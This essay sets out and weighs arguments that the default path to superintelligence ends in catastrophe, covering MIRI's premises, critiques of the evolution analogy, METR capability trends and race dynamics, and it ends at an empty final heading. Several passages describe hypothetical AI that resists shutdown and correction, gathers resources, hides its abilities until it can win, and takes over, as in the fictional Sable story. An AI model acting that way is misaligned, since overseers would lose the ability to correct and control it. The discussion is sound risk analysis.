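# The Danger of the Default Path to Superintelligence, and the Case for and against Planning for the Worst

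## The two claims and the terms they use

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. The leading AI companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a person can do, and many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. People disagree sharply about whether superintelligence would be safe for humanity and what governments should do in the meantime. Two claims are central to this dispute.

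The first claim is a forecast that the default path will probably end in existential catastrophe. The default path is the course AI development takes if companies and governments do nothing beyond what they already do. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. A milder version of the claim is only that the chance of such a catastrophe is too high to accept. The second claim is a rule for making decisions, under which planners assume that what can go wrong with superintelligence will go wrong, and choose policies accordingly.

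Advocates often make both claims together, but neither depends on the other. Someone who puts the risk at 90% has reason enough to oppose the default path without a rule about planning for the worst. Someone who puts it at 2% expects things to turn out fine but may still want governments to plan for the case where they don't, much as people with sound houses buy fire insurance. An argument that refutes one claim therefore doesn't refute the other.

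Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Most of these researchers think catastrophe improbable, but the survey doesn't establish whether a 5% risk is acceptable. Among the named experts in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates run from 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) down to less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI). Even one person's estimates can differ widely. *The Problem*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, quotes the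 Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton saying he would give governments a figure of 10% for the chance of human extinction within 20 years, and also quotes him putting the existential threat above 50%.

Yoshua Bengio, who also holds a Turing Award, illustrates the difference between the two claims. In 2023 he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), so he thought catastrophe was unlikely. Yet he and Hinton have called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, according to a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026). This doesn't prove that Bengio follows a worst-case rule, because an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits would also rule out most undertakings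 with a one-in-five chance of disaster.

### Three ways to decide

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a walker can save an hour by crossing a frozen lake, but will die if the ice breaks. If the walker has forty years left to live, or about 350,000 hours, and cares only about hours, then crossing has the higher expected value only if the chance of the ice breaking is below roughly one in 350,000.

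*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. The walker could drown on the ice but would lose at most an hour on the shore path, so maximin favors the path whether the chance of drowning is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Many people find the rule extreme because it ignores probabilities, and for the same reason the political philosopher John Rawls, who made it famous, thought it reasonable only under special conditions.

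The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. A town council follows it by roping off a frozen lake in a mild winter before anyone has measured the ice, and by removing the ropes if the ice turns out to be thick enough. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, describes the principle as incremental and balanced, with governments acting before they have scientific certainty and adjusting their measures as knowledge grows.

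For someone who puts the risk of extinction from superintelligence at 2%, the expected toll is 160 million deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive today, before counting anyone not yet born. That alone doesn't rule out the default path on expected value, because superintelligence might also prevent a great many deaths, and the calculation has to include both. Maximin doesn't use this calculation. A precautionary rule would let governments restrain development now and relax the restraints later.

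Someone who puts the danger at 2% may also want a rule because they distrust that estimate. Researchers' estimates range from zero to 70%, so any single one could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which makes a rule that doesn't depend on the estimate more attractive. For someone at 90%, the choice of rule hardly matters, provided there is a safer alternative to the default path. But planners who assume the worst about superintelligence must also assume the worst about the alternatives, including a pause.

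### What the AI terms mean

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. A company could give the same system its accounts and a contract dispute, and expect work about as good as a competent employee's. *Superintelligence* is AI well beyond that level. It would outclass humans in science, business and war much as Stockfish, the top chess program, outclasses them in chess, where no human has a realistic chance against it.

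Not everyone distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The same day, Sanders announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what others call AGI, so if Brockman is right about Astra, the ban might cover a model that OpenAI has already released. Anyone comparing forecasts or policies about "superintelligence" has to check how each one defines the term.

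*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. A misaligned system pursues other aims. Employers face a mild form of this problem when they pay sales staff for each contract, and the staff sign many contracts that customers cancel a month later.

*Existential catastrophe* means either human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power. Permanent loss of power would be like everyone living under a legal guardianship that no court could ever lift. People might live in comfort, but they would never again decide where to live or how to spend money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people who quote a probability of "doom" sometimes mean only extinction and sometimes include permanent loss of power, so two figures may not measure the same thing.

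### What "default" means

"Default" causes more confusion than any of these terms, because writers use it for different kinds of inaction.

MIRI uses "default" to mean that governments do not intervene. Its researchers call extinction the default outcome if governments fail to halt the development of superintelligence, and its leadership puts the probability of that outcome above 90%. On this reading, the default includes the companies' own safety work, however earnest.

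Holden Karnofsky, in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, uses "default" to mean that people pay little attention to the problem. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls his scenario a "basic default picture". He reaches it by "nearcasting", which means assuming that world-changing AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He likens this to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up. Companies in his scenario still test their systems, because they can't sell a product that misbehaves too visibly, and they train the AI against any bad behaviour they find. Reported incidents fall, which reassures many people, but the training may only have made the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. Karnofsky offers this as an illustration and says the details are very unlikely to match the future.

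The research organisation Forethought thinks the default path lacks advance preparation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists many challenges that Forethought does not expect to be handled well by default, including takeover by misaligned AI, takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and the question of what rights digital beings should have. The paper rejects the view that everything depends on alignment. A world that solved alignment could still be on a bad default path in Forethought's sense, because nobody had prepared its institutions for the other challenges.

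These differences affect the numbers people give. The 2023 survey question did not tell researchers what to assume about government action. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reused the question at a Harvard book talk, but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 attendees who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added words may have raised the estimates. But the attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares, MIRI's president, co-wrote, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

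A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Let *a* be the chance that governments step in, *r* the risk if they do, and *R* the risk if they don't. Then

overall risk = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *R*.

A forecaster might think the risk is 90% without government intervention and 10% with it. If she thinks intervention is 50% likely, her overall estimate is 50%. If she thinks it is 90% likely, her overall estimate is 18%. In both cases she agrees with MIRI about the default path, but if a survey asked only for her overall estimate, her answer could make her seem to disagree.

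The condition also determines what would prove a forecaster wrong. A doctor who tells a patient that an untreated infection will kill him is not wrong if the patient takes antibiotics and lives. Likewise, a forecast of catastrophe on the default path is not proved wrong if people leave that path and no catastrophe follows. But this makes it easy to credit every good outcome to the warning. Suppose that in 2040 superintelligence exists, humanity is safe and in control of its affairs, companies tightened their testing under public pressure, and no government ever halted anything. MIRI's forecast would then have failed. Karnofsky's scenario would be untested, because people did pay attention. Forethought's worry would be hard to judge without a standard for how much preparation counts. Forecasters who want credit for a conditional warning need to say beforehand what would count as heeding it.

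Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued that alarmists can also be treated unfairly. He wrote that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock them afterwards because things turned out less badly. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the passage.

### Where the claims come from

Jonas's book, published in German in 1979 and in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, is also an early source for the worst-case rule. Writing about ecological damage and biotechnology, he argued that because the stakes were so large and people's ability to predict so poor, they should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen's 2014 *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). Guillaume points out that this is stricter than the precautionary principle, since for Jonas the mere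 possibility of the worst is enough and the uncertainty never goes away. The forecast has a separate origin. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* notes that people who quote Good usually drop that proviso. Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, according to excerpts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. His paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such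 a machine early, but by 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by machines. In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) titled "Is the default outcome doom?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, because the first superintelligence might gain the power to shape the whole future, could have almost any final goal, and would probably have reason to gather resources that humans need.

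## Why superintelligent AI is expected to pursue goals nobody intended

Bostrom thought catastrophe a plausible default outcome. MIRI's researchers go further and expect it. They make the case in *The Problem*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes it at greater length with Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Together the two texts rest on five premises:

1. AI's abilities will not level off at the human level.
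2. Solving long and difficult problems takes persistent pursuit of a goal.
3. Training shapes how an AI behaves without reliably setting the goals behind the behaviour.
4. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to resist shutdown and correction, and to gather resources.
5. A system abler than humanity would win a conflict with it.

If all five hold, a company that builds superintelligence will have built something that works against humanity and wins, even if nobody instructs it to do harm. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, describes human extinction as a side effect of an AI pursuing something that would look pointless to us.

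### Ability beyond the human level

MIRI uses Go to illustrate how briefly AI stays near the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game or records of human play and overtook every human player in three days.

MIRI also thinks the human brain is a poor guide to the limits of intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a wider canal would make it harder to walk upright, so evolution couldn't simply keep enlarging the brain. A company that wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Once AI can do AI research, each improvement can speed up the next, as Good predicted.

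Go is a convenient example, though, and AI could pass the human level more slowly, as it did in chess. Chess programs were playing in human tournaments by the late 1960s, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Human ability still wasn't a ceiling, because the programs kept improving until no person could compete with them. But thirty years alongside near-human systems would give people far more time to study them than three days would.

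### Why long tasks take persistence

MIRI calls a system's behaviour goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The definition doesn't require the system to have feelings. Stockfish, a chess engine, behaves this way on a chessboard. It keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does, but it changes its methods constantly. If the opponent blocks one attack, Stockfish switches to another, and it prepares for threats many moves in advance.

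Suppose a company asks an AI to open a mine. The permit is late, a supplier goes bankrupt and the first shaft floods. To finish the project, the AI has to foresee obstacles, find ways around them and keep going, which is roughly what the chess engine Stockfish does within a game. So developers who train AI to complete long projects are also training it to persist. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this argument, that a mind trained to succeed "is being trained to want".

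People often remarked that early versions of ChatGPT didn't seem to have goals, and that they were bad at long jobs, such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. MIRI thinks these were the same observation. OpenAI's o1, which did more long-term planning than its predecessors, also behaved more tenaciously. Developers don't have to aim for this tenacity for it to appear. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the book's supplement, describes an AI that showed it in a computer-security exercise, although its makers had trained it to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack.

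Critics have little reason to dispute this premise, since AI companies are trying to build persistent agents and customers want to buy them. The disagreement is over which goals these agents will pursue.

### Why training may not set the goal

Engineers don't write goals into a modern AI. They arrange billions of numbers, called parameters, in a network. Then they give the network text to predict or tasks to do, and an algorithm called *gradient descent* adjusts the parameters so that the network scores better. Nobody can read the finished numbers and work out what they do together. Hinton said on *60 Minutes* that people designed the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution, but not the network it produces.

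The score depends on what the AI does, and many different motives can lead to the same behaviour. The book's online supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up preferring red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the owner. All of these preferences get the barn painted, so they receive the same score. They lead to different behaviour later, when the AI is more capable and has other ways to get an approving look.

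Researchers divide the problem into outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* means making sure that the training process rewards what the developers want. *Inner alignment* means getting the AI to adopt the chosen goal. A firm that pays its sales staff for each contract, and gets contracts that customers soon cancel, has an outer alignment problem because it rewarded the wrong thing. Paying only for contracts that last fixes this. But the firm may still have an inner alignment problem that a better bonus scheme won't reveal, because it may hire someone who cares only about getting its client list and sells honestly until he has it.

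MIRI regards outer alignment as unsolved too. Human values are complicated, and an AI that pursues some of them single-mindedly may violate the others. But MIRI considers inner alignment more basic, because even a perfectly chosen goal is of little use to developers who can't install it. It compares outer failures to stories about careless wishes, and inner failures to those about a summoned demon that ignores the summoner. In MIRI's view, today's developers can't yet make even a careless wish, because they can reward behaviour they can measure but have no dependable way to put a particular goal inside a network or check that it is there.

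One of the main training methods, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, shows both problems. People rate an AI's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Raters sometimes prefer flattery to the truth, and they can't judge a plan that they don't understand. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, adds that if slaveholders had done the rating, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. These are failures of outer alignment. MIRI illustrates inner alignment failure with a tiger whose trainer has taught it not to eat him. The tiger has learned which actions bring the whip, but it hasn't come to share the trainer's wish that he stay alive. A slightly cleverer tiger would realise that the whip stops when the trainer dies.

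Better tools for looking inside networks might help, but MIRI doubts they would be enough. It doesn't expect bad behaviour to have separate circuits that an engineer could find and remove, because the machinery that makes an AI resourceful at work would also make it good at seizing power. If developers reject every candidate whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with one whose dangerous reasoning is harder to see. OpenAI, too, wrote in July 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they relied on humans being able to supervise the AI. It announced a team to work on the problem, then disbanded it ten months later.

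### Why most goals would lead to conflict

The chess engine Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces because an opponent with fewer pieces has fewer ways to stop it from winning, not out of malice. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people in a similar way, almost regardless of its goal.

MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is a person who tries to switch the AI off, because the ball is less likely to reach the top if the AI isn't running. An engineer who tries to give the AI a different goal, such as rolling balls into a lake, is also an obstacle, because the AI would then stop pushing the ball up the hill, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. The AI can recognize these obstacles without any instinct for self-preservation, just by foreseeing what will happen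 to the ball.

Energy, materials and computing power help with nearly any goal. A superintelligence would have a reason to remove people because they need some of the same resources to live and could build a second superintelligence with different aims. Even an AI too powerful to regard people as a threat might kill them by accident. MIRI thinks that exponentially growing, self-replicating machinery could give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

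An argument from economics suggests that a superintelligence might find it worthwhile to keep people around. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a country that is better at producing everything still gains by trading with a less productive one. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker than by trading with it. After the automobile was invented, for example, people turned surplus horses into glue rather than continuing to trade with them.

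The chess comparison is limited because Stockfish's calculations cover only the board, so it never resists being switched off. The argument applies to systems that can represent their own off switch and the people near it, and whose goals are open-ended enough to make conflict with people worthwhile. An AI that wanted only to finish a crossword by noon would have little use for a power station. Harms thinks it may be possible to build AI with such limited ambitions, and he is working on it. But he says nobody yet knows how to guarantee it, and he expects some companies to push for the most effective agents they can get.

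### Why humanity would lose

MIRI asks readers to picture superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI equates this with two hundred years of scientific progress. That is an overestimate, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, and MIRI admits that a car a hundred times faster wouldn't let anyone shop a hundred times faster.

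MIRI answers that a fast-thinking AI would organise its work around the delays of physical experiments. Engineers who design space probes can't keep launching new versions to see what breaks, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations. A superintelligence could treat every experiment that way. It could also concentrate on tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can grow and run tests much faster than human-scale equipment. MIRI expects the AI to win a conflict with humanity for the same reason a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. It also expects the AI to hide its abilities and make itself indispensable until it could win.

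### How sure MIRI is, and on what conditions

MIRI puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90%, assuming that governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The forecast covers only superintelligence that researchers build with "anything like" the field's current understanding and methods, so it would not apply to one based on a mature science of alignment. MIRI believes that safe designs exist in principle, but it could easily see the search for them taking several generations of researchers. It is less clear whether the forecast applies to a system that developers train by gradient descent but can read and correct much better than they can today, because MIRI doesn't say how different a method has to be before it stops being "like" the current ones.

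Ninety percent is a demanding figure for an argument with five steps. Suppose a forecaster gives each premise the same probability, assuming that the ones before it hold. For the product to reach 90%, she needs to be about 98% sure of each:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90.

At 90% for each, the total is 59%. At 80%, it is 33%.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this kind of calculation in a review of the book. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training leaves it dangerously misaligned, 30% that better methods fail as well, 40% that people don't shut AI development down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI could then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%, which he still considers an insane risk.

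Harms objects that nearly any event looks unlikely if you split it into enough steps and give each a moderate probability. The steps also aren't independent. If ordinary training has failed to align an AI, some of the reasons for trusting better methods have failed too, and Harms thinks the blogger counted those reasons twice. The list also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as someone using an obedient superintelligence to make a biological weapon. These are good reasons to distrust the 2.6% estimate, but they don't show that the right number is above 90%.

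Harms says that the authors' confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks a newcomer who finishes the book as pessimistic as they are has made a mistake, because nobody should become that certain of a controversial claim from one book. This is a fair account of how an expert arrives at 90%, but part of the evidence is then experience that outsiders can't inspect. The philosopher Will MacAskill, replying to a critic in the discussion under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40% and asks how anyone can be so sure that all the safety work now under way won't be enough. The book's title sounds more certain still, but *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says it isn't meant as complete certainty. It is meant the way someone who sees a friend lifting a vial of poison would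 shout that he will die.

### The evolution analogy

The most disputed argument for MIRI's forecast is a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it left people with a taste for sugar, fat and sex because those tastes once led to more surviving children. People then invented junk food and contraception, which let them satisfy the same tastes without having more children. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect training to leave an AI with preferences that happened to go along with good scores. They expect an AI with far more power to find ways of satisfying those preferences that its makers never imagined.

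Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that natural selection and gradient descent are too different for the comparison to work. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they note that critics say their work will destroy the world. They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network directly. Selection is therefore like writing a program that trains a network without ever adjusting the network itself, so surprises are to be expected.

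They think human learning is a better comparison, since it also acts directly on the connections that produce behaviour. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. "You do get what you train for," they conclude. But medieval Christian merchants grew up with that rule, and some of them still charged interest, hiding it in currency-exchange contracts.

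Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome makes a difference, but they think this difference makes AI more dangerous. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that the human genome is only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, which left natural selection no room to encode a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the simplest way for selection to achieve that was to make them good friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour in each situation without producing friendship.

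This reply is clever, but it relies on a guess about why people became honest, and its authors say that biologists are still exploring such guesses. It does clarify what the two sides disagree about. Barnett and colleagues show that gradient descent gives developers finer control over behaviour than natural selection had. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that this same control would let an AI behave well for the wrong reasons.

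Dog breeding may be a fairer comparison than either. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* likens it to AI training because breeders, like developers, choose both the environment and the traits they reward. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay is hopeful about AI, but it acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it might replace its human owners with better ones who would never stop playing with it.

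Unlike evolution, AI development has intelligent designers who can check the results and adapt, and Harms concedes that this matters. But he doubts that they can prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet, any more than natural selection could prepare people for condoms. His example is a human mind that is copied onto a computer and then edits itself to want only accounting work. AI training contains almost nothing about how to treat such a being.

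Four of the five premises don't depend on the analogy with human evolution: that AI can surpass people, that long projects take persistence, that power helps with most goals, and that a much more capable opponent would win. Even if the analogy fails altogether, the remaining claim, about training, survives in a weaker form. The red barn example supports it without mentioning evolution, and a comment under *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes the same point in technical terms: an AI trained with a certain reward doesn't necessarily have the goal of maximizing that reward, or even know what it is.

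The barn example shows that good behaviour is compatible with many motives, but not that dangerous motives are likely. Evolution seemed to provide evidence that they are, because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and the result drifted away from what selection favoured. MIRI also argues that most possible goals would be bad for people, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Barnett and colleagues observe that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might have many motives, including a plot to poison the office, and that nobody fears poisoning just because it is possible. That is reasonable for coworkers, with whom people have long experience, but nobody has any experience with superintelligence.

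Someone who gives up the evolution analogy might therefore put the chance of dangerously wrong goals at 50% instead of 98%. If she remains 98% sure of each of the other premises, her overall estimate falls from 90% to about 46%, which is much lower than MIRI's figure but still about nine times the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

### Which premises remain open

In a review on the law and security site Lawfare, Kraus accepts much of the book's reasoning but thinks it doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before anyone builds one.

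Kraus notes that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineer who could pause it and run tests. Nor did evolution have to produce something useful that complied with the law, as AI companies do. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare alignment to building space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against hackers, all of which leave little room for error. Kraus thinks such comparisons can be made to support either side. Nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, whereas the forerunners of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. AI might also help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus grants the difficulty but finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever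 enough to be useful and aligned well enough not to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that humanity will get only one chance. That claim depends on a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that isn't, which Kraus doesn't think they have established.

Kraus also questions whether a misaligned AI would win, because intelligence isn't the same as power. The book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus reads the story as a list of places where people could have stopped it. Sable's makers and the laboratories could have guarded their computers better, and cheaper AI models could have checked Sable's messages for signs of a plot. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply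 that people wouldn't know how to align those agents either, and that the agents might cooperate and leave humans out. So this premise partly depends on the one about training, because a single rogue AI would have a much harder time if developers could align most AI systems reasonably well.

The forecast also assumes that nobody intervenes beforehand, though this isn't among the five premises. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics when the book came out. Yet Sable's makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI even after the plague begins. Kraus found this hard to believe of a world with AI that advanced. Sanders's bill to outlaw superintelligence somewhat supports Kraus's view by showing that at least some legislators are already alarmed, but the bill has not become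 law.

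## Why competition and speed add to the danger

MIRI's forecast depends on alignment being very hard. Someone who thinks a careful team could solve it in ten years may still fear the default path, because the team may not have ten years. Companies and countries are competing to build more capable AI, and those that stop for safety work risk falling behind. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous if its owner had bad goals.

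### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then works out the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's *time horizon*. In March 2025, METR's Kwa, West and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the horizon of the leading models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements with much longer tasks. The horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, and the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). At this rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with slightly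 more than threefold at the earlier rate.

The trend has held up better than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

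A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. AI does best when a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates the newest models as borderline on this kind of task, while those of a year earlier were clearly below standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none did them to the standard required of an employee.

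Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its models in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI's horizon on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be only about 18 months behind the forecasts. Naam thinks it is growing much more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon fell further behind the forecasts between June and October 2026. Four months at one company is a short record, but if he is right, there is a good deal more time than METR's trend suggests.

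AI is also doing more of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety. The company calls that figure conservative because work that helps safety and capability equally counts as capability work.

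METR's researchers had inside access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though they would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

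The estimate surprised even people who expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of arriving by November. They now think that in 2027 AI researchers will probably become so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, and METR's report influenced it more than any other single source.

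### Why a solvable problem may not be solved in time

In a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that researchers need enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next generation of AI will be safe. AI can do much of this research, he writes, but how much it finishes still depends on how much time it has.

Suppose alignment needs five more years of research and superintelligence is four years away, so alignment will be a year late. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of both. Superintelligence arrives in two years and the alignment solution in two and a half, which is still too late. Help from AI closes the gap only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up progress toward superintelligence, or if developers stop and wait.

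Governments could also have too little time to react. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought think the default path will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. If everything except diplomacy had moved ten times as fast, negotiators would have had a little over two years instead of 23. Sceptics of the forecast point out that new inventions still have to be procured and produced, which would give institutions longer to react.

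### Carlsmith's two-country race

Competitors may hurry to build superintelligence even if more time would make everyone safer. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each build it. One thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10%. That country would also rather lead the world than live in one led by its rival.

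Carlsmith gives only the probabilities, so some invented values help to show what follows from them. Let extinction be worth 0 to your country, a world it leads 1, a world its rival leads 0.5, and a world they share 0.75. Suppose that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are then:

| | Rival races | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **You race** | 0.35 | 0.50 |
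| **You go slowly** | 0.20 | 0.675 |

If you expect your rival to race, racing is better for you too, with a payoff of 0.35 rather than 0.20. Getting there first reduces the risk of extinction from 60% to 50% and gives you a say in what comes after. But if you expect your rival to go slowly, going slowly is better, because racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leading the world isn't worth that much to you. If your rival reasons the same way, both countries can settle into racing or into restraint, and neither will want to change course alone.

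Carlsmith's example is closer to a *stag hunt* than to a *prisoner's dilemma*, the game people often compare an AI race to. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others to stay does better by staying too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, though they would both have been better off staying silent.

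Whether your country does better by racing therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. With the values in the table, it does better by going slowly if it puts that chance below about 54%, and by racing if it puts it higher. A government that announces that its rival is bound to race may push the rival's own estimate past the same threshold, and Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

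American politicians already talk about AI as a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in which case an American push to win could start a race.

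### What breaks the model

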